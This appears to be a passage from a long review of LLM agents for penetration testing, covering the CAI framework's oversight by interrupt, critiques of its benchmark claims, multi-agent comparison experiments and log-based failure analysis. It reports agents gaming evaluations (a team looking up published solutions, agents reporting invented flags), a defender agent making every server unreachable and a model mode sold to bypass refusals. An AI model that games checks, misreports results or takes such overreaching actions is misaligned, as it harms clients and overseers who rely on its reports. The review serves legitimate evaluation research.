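A person can intervene at any point in a CAI run by pressing Ctrl+C and then giving the agent a hint or a new instruction. The 2025 paper, the manual and the *Architecture* page do not describe an approval gate like the one in the OpenAI SDK.

If nobody reacts, a run that has reached a gate stays stopped, but a run with only an interrupt continues. The interrupt therefore works only if someone is watching, understands the output and reacts in time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI could find a flaw in a commercial robot, exploit it to take full control and then apply a fix in under ten seconds. A supervisor who objected to the takeover would have had a few seconds to read the output and interrupt the run. In another of their tests, a single researcher monitored several runs in separate terminals, and a dangerous command in one could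 easily have gone through while the researcher was reading another.

An interrupt does have an advantage over a gate, because a person can use it at any point in a run and not only where the designer expected trouble. Professional bug hunters who tried CAI liked being able to follow its actions in real time. They noticed that it looked at only some of the web domains they had given it before moving on to exploitation. A gate on dangerous commands wouldn't have caught this, because skipping a domain doesn't involve running a command.

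If CAI's Linux tool required approval for every command, the person supervising it would get a request for each directory listing and would soon stop reading them. It would make more sense to require approval only for a short list of commands that can't be undone, and to keep Ctrl+C as the way to interrupt everything else.

### The 2025 results

The main comparison covers 54 CTF exercises and uses models that newer ones have long since surpassed. CAI had one attempt at each exercise, with up to 100 interactions. The human time for each exercise was the best competitor's time. CAI's times total about 31 hours and the human times about 355, which gives the ratio of 11.

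To compare costs, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues multiplied the same human hours by €45 an hour and got $17,218, against $109 in model fees for CAI. The $109 doesn't include the time of the people who ran CAI and sometimes helped it.

CAI's speed relative to the humans varied widely with the difficulty of the exercise. It was 799 times faster on exercises rated very easy, about as fast on easy ones, and 11 times faster on medium ones. It was slower on hard exercises, at 0.91 times the humans' speed, and on the single "insane" one, at 0.65 times. It was also slower in cryptography and in binary exploitation (attacking flaws in compiled programs).

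A few exercises account for most of the overall ratio. On SpookyPass, a very easy puzzle, CAI needed 19 seconds and the human record was 4 days and 19 hours. Two forensics puzzles, also very easy, have human records of more than two days each. The best competitors probably didn't work on these puzzles for days, and the clock more likely ran from publication until somebody got round to them. The human time for the robotics exercises is exactly 84 hours, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement. These exercises and the three puzzles make up about 88% of all the human time. Without them, CAI's lead falls from 11 times to about 1.4 times.

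The results on Hack The Box, a training platform, support the same conclusion. Its "machines" are whole systems that take several steps to break into, and CAI was slower than the fastest human on 10 of the 11 it attempted. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that people compete much harder on the machines than on the short puzzles, which makes the machines the more realistic benchmark. They add that CAI could attack all 11 at once and finish in about six hours, compared with 16 for the humans. But the 16 hours is the sum of the record times for each machine, and if different people set those records, they could work in parallel too.

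Another problem with treating the ratio as a measure of the framework is that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used the best-performing combination of model and pattern for each exercise. A team with a new target doesn't know in advance which combination will perform best, so the published times are closer to the best that CAI could do than to what a user should have expected. The comparison with humans isn't necessarily unfair, since the human times also come from the best competitor in each exercise.

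A second experiment tested different models in the same simple agent, which had a single prompt and only the Linux tool. On 23 selected exercises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, o3-mini solved 14, and the weakest model, a small version of Qwen, solved 8. Changing the model therefore more than doubled the score without any handoffs. A more elaborate pattern could have added at most four solutions to Claude's total.

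Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless write that sophisticated patterns "dramatically outperform" minimal ones. They don't report testing those patterns on the same 23 exercises with the same model, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

### Does a person improve the results?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also write that their benchmarks "consistently reveal" that human intervention raises success rates and shortens solution times, particularly in cryptography and reverse engineering. The charts they cite compare CAI with humans and one model with another, but none compares CAI with and without human help.

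Some observations in the paper make it plausible that human hints helped. One of DeepSeek V3's 13 solutions in the model comparison needed human assistance, as did some Hack The Box exercises. CAI got 80 to 90% of the way through hard exercises by itself on a first run, and with a person's help it could take on an "insane" one. But the paper doesn't report how many hints were given or what they contained, and a second unaided attempt might also have succeeded.

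The bug-bounty trial doesn't answer the question either, because everyone in it used CAI. Over one week, a group of mostly non-professional testers reported six bugs and three professional bug hunters reported four. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that CAI lets beginners find bugs at a rate comparable to experts, but the platforms' responses give this little support. The platforms marked two of the first group's reports as duplicates and one as merely informative, and rejected another. Of the professionals' four reports, three were still awaiting assessment and one was out of scope.

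*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a later study in which one novice using CAI competed against people without it. The study tests how much CAI helps a person. To measure how much a human operator improves CAI's results, researchers would have to run the same model and pattern on the same exercises with and without an operator, and log every hint. None of the project's publications discussed here reports such an experiment.

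### Changes and new results through 2026

Alias Robotics released CAI 1.0 in March 2026. That month it also announced an "Unrestricted Mode" for its security model, alias1, intended for work that a model's refusals would interfere with (Alias Robotics, 2026). Version 1.0.4 followed in April, adding stronger protection for prompts and a Selection Agent that routes work (Alias Robotics, *Security Automation*, 2026). The company now also offers a paid edition and advertises that its features are more than six months ahead of the open-source version. Outsiders who inspect the public code may therefore be looking at a different system from the one paying customers run.

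Later tests corrected the early robotics result, in which CAI was 741 times faster than humans. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that CAI with alias1 solved only 6 of 27 robotics exercises, mostly the simpler ones. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) used CAI for both attack and defence. The attacking agent succeeded in 79% of cases against an undefended humanoid robot and in 75% against an undefended robotic lawn mower. With a defence system that included a CAI agent, the success rates fell to 14% and 8%. The system also had a firewall, hardened settings and forensic logging, so the result doesn't show how much the agent contributed.

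CAI also won first place and $50,000 in the 2025 Neurogrid competition, with 41 of 45 flags. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then added a program that extracts a map of possible attacks from the agent's logs, calculates good strategies for attacker and defender, and puts a summary into the agent's prompt. Over 44 tests, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%. The researchers call the result "human-guided AI", but the guidance during a run comes from a calculation, so this is not the missing test of a human operator.

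The most informative comparison of CAI with other frameworks came from CAI's developer in May 2026. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five frameworks on 33 exercises. Claude Code and Codex, two general coding agents, solved 15 each. CAI, though built for security, solved 7, the fewest of the five. It had fewer tools and stricter limits on cost and length, which may explain part of the gap, and each framework had only one run per exercise.

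Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran four of the frameworks side by side. The team solved 17 exercises when the frameworks worked separately and 19 when they shared a notes file. The researchers treat this as evidence that exchanging findings helps. They list five exercises that the team solved only with the notes file, but a net gain of two would then require three losses, and they list fewer. CAI solved three of those five exercises without ever reading or writing a note.

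## A 600-run experiment on when extra agents help

CAI's developers left open how much its more elaborate patterns improve on a single agent. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, studied a similar question with their own agents. They ran five arrangements of agents on the same 20 targets, with the same prompts and tools, and counted the vulnerabilities each arrangement found and confirmed. Three agents working separately found the most, a single agent found them most cheaply, and a team led by a planner did worst.

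### Five arrangements on the same targets

Ten of the targets are web services and ten are compiled programs. Each has one main vulnerability that an attacker can reach over the network, and no two of these vulnerabilities are of the same type. The programs have only 15 to 44 lines of code. Each arrangement attempted every target with and without the source code, using each of three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2). That makes 5 × 20 × 2 × 3 = 600 runs, or 120 per arrangement.

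A run counts as a validated finding if the system names the right type of vulnerability and a working test confirms it. If it names the right type but no test succeeds, the result is partial. An ordinary program, not a language model, scores the runs against the known answers. Each run had the same maximum budget, but the three separate agents used about three times as much of it as the single agent.

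The arrangements are simpler than their names suggest:

- **Single agent.** One agent writes an ordered list of suspected vulnerabilities and tests them in turn until a test succeeds.
- **Independent agents.** Three copies of the single agent work on the target without any contact. The framework returns the best of their results, preferring a confirmed vulnerability and then the one with the highest confidence.
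- **Peer voting.** Three agents examine the target separately, and each votes for its top suspicion. The team tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up.
- **Central planner.** A planner writes an ordered list, but the team tests only the first item. A specialist tries to exploit it, and if that works, a validator repeats the test.
- **Hybrid.** Two branches each write a list. The team tests the planner's first suspicion and one alternative, and keeps the better result. A validator may then repeat the test.

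Agents in these teams pass on little more than a suspicion or a vote. The validators can only recheck the suspicion the team has already chosen, so they can't send anyone back to try another. The experiment therefore tests only these designs, not everything planning or discussion could achieve.

| Arrangement | Validated findings (of 120) | Cost per validated finding | With source code (95% interval) | Without source code (95% interval) |
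|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 61 (50.8%) | $0.058 | 68.3% (50.0–85.0) | 33.3% (16.7–51.7) |
| Independent agents | 77 (64.2%) | $0.143 | 75.0% (56.7–90.0) | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) |
| Peer voting | 55 (45.8%) | $0.212 | 66.7% (46.7–85.0) | 25.0% (10.0–41.7) |
| Central planner | 44 (36.7%) | $0.115 | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) | 20.0% (8.3–35.0) |
| Hybrid | 62 (51.7%) | $0.155 | 71.7% (53.3–88.3) | 31.7% (15.0–48.3) |

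The intervals overlap heavily and are wide because there are only 20 targets. Comparing two arrangements target by target is more precise, since it removes the differences in difficulty between targets. Without source code, the independent agents beat the single agent by 20.0 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 33.3. With source code, the lead is 6.7 points, and the interval starts at zero. Of the 16 findings that the independent agents added, 12 came from runs without source code.

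Access to the code mattered more than the arrangement of agents, raising the overall rate from 32.7% to 67.0%. The type of target mattered even more, as the rate was 74.3% for web services and 25.3% for compiled programs. The choice of model barely changed the number of findings, but each one cost $0.047 with Kimi K2 and $0.258 with GPT-5.2, a larger difference than any between arrangements.

### What the 16 extra findings cost

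At $0.143 per validated finding, the independent agents look about two and a half times as expensive as the single agent. But that average includes the 61 findings that a single agent could have made at its own, lower price. A team deciding whether to pay for two more agents should look at the cost of the additional findings:

- Single agent: 61 × $0.058 ≈ $3.54
- Independent agents: 77 × $0.143 ≈ $11.01
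- Each extra finding: ($11.01 − $3.54) ÷ 16 ≈ $0.47

So each extra finding cost about eight times the single agent's average. Almost any organisation would pay 47 cents to learn of a real vulnerability, so on these targets the independent agents are still the better choice. The ratio would matter more on a large network, where one run might cost hundreds of dollars. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that all security agents should be compared by their success at a given cost, partly because a SOC has to investigate within a budget.

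A team could also get three tries more cheaply by running one agent and starting another only after a failure. The independent agents all run even if the first would have confirmed the vulnerability alone. The single agent failed 59 times, so this approach would need at most 118 further runs. If each cost the average of about 3 cents, each extra finding would cost about 22 cents instead of 47, although the team would wait longer for some results.

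Peer voting cost about $11.66 in total, more than the independent agents, and confirmed 22 fewer vulnerabilities.

### Why three tries gain so little

If one try succeeds with probability *p*, three independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. For the single agent's 50.8% success rate, the formula gives 88%, or about 106 findings in 120 runs, but the three agents made only 77.

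The formula assumes that every target is equally hard, but difficulty varied widely here. With source code, all 15 runs succeeded on 9 of the 20 targets and all 15 failed on another 4. Without source code, all runs succeeded on 2 targets and all failed on 7. A second or third agent adds nothing on a target where every run succeeds or every run fails.

Leaving out the targets that no run solved in the given mode removes 33 of the 120 runs. The single agent succeeded in 61 of the remaining 87, or 70%, and the formula then predicts about 85 findings, which is much closer to 77. The remaining targets still differ in difficulty, and the three agents share a model and a prompt, so they probably repeat some of one another's mistakes.

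All 49 partial results in the experiment came from the four targets that no run solved with access to the source code. The systems often recognised the vulnerabilities in these targets, which included a race condition (a flaw that depends on precise timing), but never produced a test that confirmed one. Better tools for testing such vulnerabilities would probably help more than a fourth agent.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, got a very similar result. Their single agent, running on GPT-5, attempted 30 web challenges three times each. It succeeded in 45 of the 90 runs (50%) and solved 19 of the 30 challenges (63%) at least once. If the challenges had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it should have solved about 26.

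### Is central planning to blame?

The central planner's team confirmed 17 fewer vulnerabilities than the single agent, but central planning may not be the reason. The single agent could test its whole list, while the planner's team gave up if the first item was wrong. The planner may have ranked the right answer second, in which case the specialist never received it.

The other results fit this explanation. The planner's team tested one suspicion and had the lowest score. Peer voting and the hybrid tested up to two and scored 45.8% and 51.7%. The single agent, with its full list, scored 50.8%, and three agents with full lists scored 64.2%. The planner's team also named the correct type of vulnerability in only 52 runs, compared with 71 for the single agent, so most of the gap between them arose before any agent attempted an exploit.

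Still, a planner that wrote worse lists would produce the same numbers. Someone could tell the two explanations apart by letting the planner's team test its whole list, or by limiting the single agent to its first suspicion. The messages saved from each run might already show how often the planner had the right answer further down its list.

Bouchari and colleagues built a planner that explores the target first, then writes a plan and passes it to an executor and an evaluator. The executor can then keep trying for up to 50 steps. Before each action runs, the evaluator scores the executor's reasons and can block the action up to three times, so it serves as an approval gate run by a model.

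| Arrangement (GPT-5) | Challenges solved at least once (of 30) | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |

The added roles made the system more reliable and cut the cost per successful run from $1.80 to about $1.00, but they did not extend the range of challenges it could solve. Most of the saving came from failed runs, which ended sooner when the system had a plan. Successful runs took about 11 steps under every arrangement, but the executor alone tended to search aimlessly when it was stuck. In one run it found a way past a filter and then spent its remaining steps looking through the site's image files for the flag.

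Running all the roles once also looks like a better use of money than running a single agent repeatedly. Three executor runs per challenge cost $2.70 and solved 19 challenges. One run with all the roles cost $0.59 and solved 17.7 on average, though it took nearly three times as long as a single executor run. The gain of eight successes in 90 runs is modest, and Bouchari and colleagues did not test the planner without the evaluator. Even so, their results make it hard to attribute the losses in the 600-run experiment to central planning in general.

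Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19 of the 30 challenges with one attempt at each, and it rarely started sub-agents. The systems shared this limit partly because they all lacked certain tools, such as a browser, which they needed for the three challenges on cross-site scripting (attacks that run code in a visitor's browser).

### Attackers and defenders on a cyber range

Communication between agents might help more on a network than on a 30-line program. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested this on Dante, a practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags. They compared a single attacker, a main agent with parallel sub-agents that could not see one another's work, and a team with a shared communication channel. In the last two, the main agent decided how many others to start. Each session lasted about eight hours.

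With Claude Opus 4.6, the best single-agent run and the best run with parallel sub-agents each captured 14 flags. The communicating team reported 19, but the researchers found that it had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14. This doesn't show that the three setups performed equally, because the solutions might have helped with some of the team's 14 flags, or the team might have captured more if it hadn't spent time looking up solutions. The researchers still used the team for their later attacks on larger networks because it could coordinate across network segments. The choice of model made a clearer difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 captured at most 8 flags.

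In the same study, the researchers defended a simulated company network of 30 machines in two ways, first with a separate agent on each machine and then with one agent that had administrator access to all of them. Both approaches reduced the attacker's flags from 20 to none. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 30 agents cost $63 and the single agent cost $1.31, but with a smaller model, alias2-mini, the two cost about the same. Neither approach would suit a real company, because the defenders succeeded by making every server unreachable.

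In another exercise, the alias2-mini defender started 66 parallel agents. None of them changed the default passwords on the monitoring system, and one locked the whole defence out of its own machine. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

### What general research on agent teams adds

Outside security, researchers have often compared a team with one attempt by one agent, which gives the team more computing and more chances to be right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to separate these advantages from the benefit of communication. The method splits a team's apparent gain into two parts:

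team − single attempt = (repeated attempts − single attempt) + (team − repeated attempts)

Only the last part can count as a benefit of coordination. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a debate among five agents scored 4.5 points higher than a single attempt. A simple vote over five separate answers scored 7.6 points higher than a single attempt, so adding debate lowered the score by 3.1 points. Across the studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons that also had a result for repeated attempts. In 53 of those, the team did no better than the repeated attempts. The independent agents in the 600-run experiment also amount to repeated attempts, so their lead over the single agent isn't evidence that coordination helps.

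Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also shows when communication could help in principle. Let Y be the right answer, S the information that every agent has, and X₁ to X_K the private information of agents 1 to K. If the private information adds nothing about Y beyond S, written in information theory as I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then messages between the agents can't add anything either, because they are only processed versions of what the agents already had, and processing can't create information about Y. A team may still do better because it reasons for longer, but a single agent could do that as well.

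This result assumes that the agents get no new information from tools, so it does not rule out useful communication in a penetration test. If one agent has read a password on a web server and another has found a login page on a database, each has something the other needs. But the agents must also recognise which facts matter and pass them on. In an experiment that split the evidence among agents, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that their debate did worse than random guessing.

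In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the same five types of arrangement on tasks that use tools. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark with matched compute limits. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator outperformed a single agent by 80.8%, because agents could research filings, news and operations separately. On a crafting game in which each step depends on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. The average effect of using a team across all the benchmarks was −0.3%.

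Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that, as a rule of thumb, extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The 600-run experiment only partly supports this rule. The independent agents did gain far more without source code, where the single agent scored 33.3%, than with it, where the single agent scored 68.3%. But the other three teams scored below the single agent without source code, even though its 33.3% was under the 45% threshold.

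Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with a central coordinator. For these figures, the researchers used the length of the runs to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures; they did not count wrong answers. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for other factors.

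Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *AutoSwarm*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, on the same crafting game and found a different ranking. A single agent solved 60.7% of the problems and independent agents solved 70.1%. A central coordinator, peer discussion and a hybrid all did worse than the single agent, at 48.7%, 39.3% and 52.1%. Independent agents did worst in the earlier study, which split a fixed budget among the agents, so how researchers divide the budget may determine which arrangement does best.

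AutoSwarm, the researchers' own system, had the highest score, 74.4%. Each assignment in it states what the agent must deliver and what counts as acceptable. A reviewer can send the work back, and no other agent can build on a result until the reviewer has accepted it. Without the review, the score fell to 61.5%, almost the level of a single agent. This supports the view that a reviewer needs the power to order a correction, which the validators in the 600-run experiment lacked. However, AutoSwarm solved only five more of the 117 problems than the independent agents did, and the researchers ran each system only once.

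### The case for teams on long tasks

A team of agents should have its clearest advantage on long tasks, yet none of the programs in the 600-run experiment was long enough to strain a context window. David and Gervais added a pilot with two codebases of more than 10,000 lines, but they consider two targets too few to change their conclusions.

That advantage comes from separate context windows. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), it depends on the longest text that any one model call must handle, not the total across the task. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents match or beat teams when both can use the same amount of reasoning, but they also expect teams to catch up when a single agent can no longer use its context well.

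In cyber range sessions of more than eight hours, CAI summarised earlier messages to make room, and the summaries left out passwords and scan results. The attacker then rescanned machines and repeated attacks it had already completed. Saving the findings for each machine in a file reduced the problem but did not end it.

*SearchSwarm* (2026) describes delegation as a way for one model to manage its context. But delegation carries the same risk as the central planner's handoff, because the main agent sees only the final report and loses anything the report leaves out.

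The largest advantage for a team in security comes from Incalmo, which attacks networks of many machines. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), it succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated company networks, while the best single-agent system succeeded on 3. Incalmo has a planning model, expert agents that carry out its instructions, and a service that keeps a permanent record of the machines and possible attack routes. Much of the advantage may come from that record, which a single agent could also use, rather than from having several agents. ARTEMIS, which researchers tried on a live university network, is another team that has worked at this scale.

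*COHORT* (2026) reports a large gain from using several agents in defence. Its agents propose changes to stop an attack, which is then rerun on an emulated network to test them. A single agent's changes worked 10.7% of the time, at $0.09 per attempt. Specialised agents reached 38.6% at $0.22, and adding a critic raised this to 46.7% at $0.47. If those average costs include failed attempts, the specialists were cheapest per working change, at about $0.57, compared with $0.84 for the single agent and $1.01 with the critic. Repeated attempts narrowed the gap in success. With up to ten attempts, the single agent found at least one working change in 78% of runs, compared with 95% for the specialists and 98% with the critic.

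AutoSwarm also improved results on 20 long programming tasks, by 10 to 15 percentage points with three models. With two runs per task, that is four to six more successes out of 40. The single agent did not get the same amount of computing, so some of the gain may come from extra work rather than from how the agents shared it.

Even on work that divides well, a larger team isn't always more efficient. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that average token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Each additional agent beyond that raised both the average and the total.

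## What the logs of 13 penetration-testing frameworks show

Success rates, like those in the 600-run experiment, show which arrangement of agents does better but only hint at why runs fail. Finding out why requires reading the logs. For *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open penetration-testing frameworks on the same exercises. These runs and follow-up tests produced more than 1,500 execution logs, and over 15 people with a background in cybersecurity spent four months reading them.

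### Simple systems near the top

The benchmark consists of 22 web exercises (9 easy, 9 medium and 4 hard) from a collection by the company XBOW. Each framework attempted every exercise twice with the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. A flag was worth 2, 3 or 5 points depending on difficulty, so the maximum score is 2 × (9 × 2 + 9 × 3 + 4 × 5) = 130.

Peng and colleagues also tested two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, as baselines, giving them little more than a short prompt and a terminal. The table shows the baselines and the six best frameworks.

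| System | Arrangement in practice | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Several agents | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | Several agents | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Comp | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Several agents | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| *Kimi CLI (baseline)* | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| *Claude Code (baseline)* | Single agent | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
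| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrike | Single agent | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |

Three of the six best frameworks worked as single agents, although two of them had a second agent that they didn't use in these runs. XBow-Comp could have called a sub-agent to write scripts, and CyberStrike had an agent for summarising long conversations. The other seven frameworks scored between 18 and 54, with an adapted version of PentestGPT in last place.

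Both baselines beat nine of the 13 specialised frameworks. Small score gaps in the table mean little, since one medium flag is worth three points and there were only two runs per exercise. Claude Code's one-point lead over Tinyctfer, which is built on Claude Code, is worth less than a single flag. But the logs suggest how a specialised design can hinder an agent. Tinyctfer had to test each idea by writing and running a Python script, while the plain coding agent could send a request from the terminal and read the reply immediately.

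In CTFSOLVER, the best framework, an agent explores the site and suggests possible vulnerabilities. Several identical agents then follow different suggestions at the same time, and when one finds the flag, the rest stop. These agents hardly communicate, so the result fits the 600-run experiment, in which independent agents did best. Closer cooperation often went wrong. H-Pentest's working agent received conflicting advice from three planners. In CHYing, the planner usually offered two options, but the main agent often just took the higher-rated one, so the other was wasted.

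The scores also depend on how well a framework suits its model. XBow-Comp's score rose from 77 to 99 with Claude Opus 4.6 but fell to 55 with GPT-5.2. XBow-Comp treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the task, and GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped this way after about 20 of its 100 allowed rounds.

### When dividing the context saves tokens

A single agent's history grows as it works, so each call to the model usually uses more tokens than the last. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two consecutive calls use 21,000 tokens early in a run and 81,000 later. An agent with a narrow assignment starts with a short history and often finishes before that history grows long.

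On medium exercises, CTFSOLVER's successful runs averaged 111 model calls and XBow-Comp's averaged 47, yet both used about 1.5 million tokens. Both frameworks also solved the same hard exercise twice. On that exercise, CTFSOLVER needed 104 calls and 1.59 million tokens (about 15,300 per call), while XBow-Comp needed 52 calls and 1.92 million tokens (about 36,900 per call). CTFSOLVER used 17% fewer tokens despite making twice as many calls, plausibly because it divides the context, though two runs per framework are not much evidence.

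Using several agents can also waste tokens. SickHackShark's agents kept writing long reports and reading them back, and its tool descriptions alone took up about 7,000 tokens. But low token use is not always a good sign. CHYing and H-Pentest used few tokens partly because they discarded information they later needed.

### Lost facts, misleading knowledge and unfinished chains

H-Pentest summarises its history once that history exceeds 6,400 tokens, which is very early for a penetration test. A detail from the first scan may matter only after the agent has found a second vulnerability, and by then the summary may have dropped it. CHYing keeps only the ten latest messages, and in the logs it repeats attempts that had already failed.

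Separate notes help only if the agent reads them. Tinyctfer often wrote notes but read them in just two runs. In one, it was compiling its final summary, and in the other, the notes led it to keep trying the wrong kind of attack. Its notes could also be too brief. After one failed test it recorded "Payload 8: BLOCKED" but left out the site's message saying which input it had refused, which it needed for the next attempt. SickHackShark avoids unread notes by inserting its notes into every model call.

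In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) classified 200 failed runs from five frameworks by hand. Missing tools, wrong commands and gaps in knowledge accounted for 42% of the failures. The other 58% were failures of planning and memory, including forgotten context (18%) and attack chains the agent could not complete (12%). The proportions depend heavily on the task. Better tools would have resolved 68% of the failures on short web exercises, but only 21% on a network of five machines.

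Many frameworks let the agent search a collection of security documents to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. Peng and colleagues removed this collection from six frameworks. Two scores fell, by 4 and 6 points, and four rose. Cruiser's score changed the most, rising from 42 to 57. Its collection included a list of common passwords, and the agent relied on the list so heavily that it got stuck at simple login pages. Without the collection, the agent worked out the right password.

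The password list may not explain the whole improvement, though. Cruiser gained seven flags, but the logs show completed searches of the collection in only nine of its 44 original runs. The list could account for all seven flags only if nearly every search had made Cruiser miss one, so chance probably played a part.

Stored knowledge helped most when it was specific and tested. One exercise contained a publicly known flaw in the Apache web server. The agent identified the flaw in 25 of 30 runs but captured the flag in only 8. CTFSOLVER had a tested script for this flaw that ran automatically, and it succeeded in both runs with the script and failed in both runs without it.

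Another exercise, number 022, requires the agent to combine two vulnerabilities. In 10 of the 30 runs, the agent didn't find everything it needed. In 11, it found everything but didn't try to combine the vulnerabilities, and in 4 it tried but failed. The other 5 runs completed the chain. Two of those came from LuaN1ao and SickHackShark, which explicitly record their findings and carry them into later steps. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, three single-agent frameworks that keep no such record also completed the chain reliably.

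### How an invented flag ends a run

Eight of the 13 frameworks reported a flag that did not exist. Six did so with DeepSeek, in 28 combinations of framework and exercise, nine of which involved CHYing. The other two, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp, did so only after the researchers replaced DeepSeek with another model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, so changing to a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

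In exercise 028, for example, an agent has to exploit two vulnerabilities in how the site handles files to reach the flag. The home page also contains text in base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse.

1. The agent reads the home page and notices the encoded text.
2. It decodes the text and gets `{I'm_a_Script_Kiddie}`, a joke about unskilled hackers.
3. The model sees a phrase in curly brackets, which resembles a flag, and declares that it has found the flag.
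4. The framework submits the phrase and ends the run, although the agent has not found the real flag.

A program that compares the submission with the flag the organisers placed in the exercise would catch this error. Checking whether the flag appears in a tool result, as CAI's flag discriminator could do, would miss it because the submitted text was on the page. Peng and colleagues compared submissions with the organisers' flags for scoring, so invented flags earned no points, but by then the runs had ended. The framework needs the result before it stops, so that it can send the agent back to work after a wrong answer.

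A real penetration test has no preset flag, but the client could put a random value in a file that outsiders shouldn't be able to read, and a program could check whether the agent's report contains that value. The agent must not be able to produce the evidence itself. In one run of exercise 022, SickHackShark uploaded a test file containing a made-up flag. The site displayed the file's contents, and the agent mistook its own text for the real flag.

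Some errors come from the framework rather than the model. One framework, sub-agent, searches the model's output for anything that looks like a flag. In one run, it stopped when the model wrote the placeholder `flag{...}`, although the model had never reported finding the flag. Developers can fix this kind of error in the code.

### Traces as a way to find faults

Peng and colleagues had to work with whatever each framework logged, and the logs had no common format. In *Cyber-Agent-Flow*, Acosta, Taneem Nazim and colleagues (2026) built a recorder for studying how security agents behave. It stores the prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and the output of each command, and it keeps a human analyst's notes next to the steps they concern.

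In penetration tests where the agent had to go through one machine to reach another, the traces showed loops of redundant reasoning, repeated tool calls and steps in an inefficient order. A success rate would not show these faults because an agent can waste half its steps and still reach the target.

When a run fails, developers want to know which step to fix. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. Step accuracy is the probability that a method picks this step. Agent accuracy only requires the method to pick a step by the right agent, which is easier because an agent may act dozens of times in a run.

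### Where the error shows and where it began

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to change to the project's folder at step 2. The command failed without any output, and the agent took the silence for success. It then built a website in the wrong folder, and by step 6 it was taking its location for granted. The first visible sign came at step 23, when another command reported that the folder did not contain the project. That command was correct, so examining step 23 alone would not show where the agent went wrong.

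Security agents make the same kind of mistake. In its failed run on exercise 022, LuaN1ao misidentified the site's programming language during reconnaissance. It later realised that it had to combine two vulnerabilities, but the attack failed at the exploitation stage because LuaN1ao had prepared it for the wrong language.

With several agents, it can also be unclear which one is responsible for an error. Suppose one agent invents a flag and a second agent, the checker, approves it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker approved the flag. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) would blame the agent that invented the flag, because that was the earliest decisive error and it was never repaired. Both answers are reasonable, but they lead to different fixes, so a team that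 relies on an automated tool to assign blame should know which rule it uses.

### How well automated methods find the mistake

Current methods identify the agent responsible for a failure much more often than the exact step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this gap for every method it compares. The results below come mostly from coding, web and planning tasks, not from security work.

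| Failures examined | Average length of a run | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,257 with deliberately inserted errors | 6 steps | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| 126 natural failures | 9 steps | RecordRoute | 37.5% |
| 218 natural failures | 27 steps | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| 220 natural failures, almost the same set | 27 steps | An agent that searches the full trace | 30.3% |
| 1,140 natural failures | 156 steps | RCTA | 24.1% |

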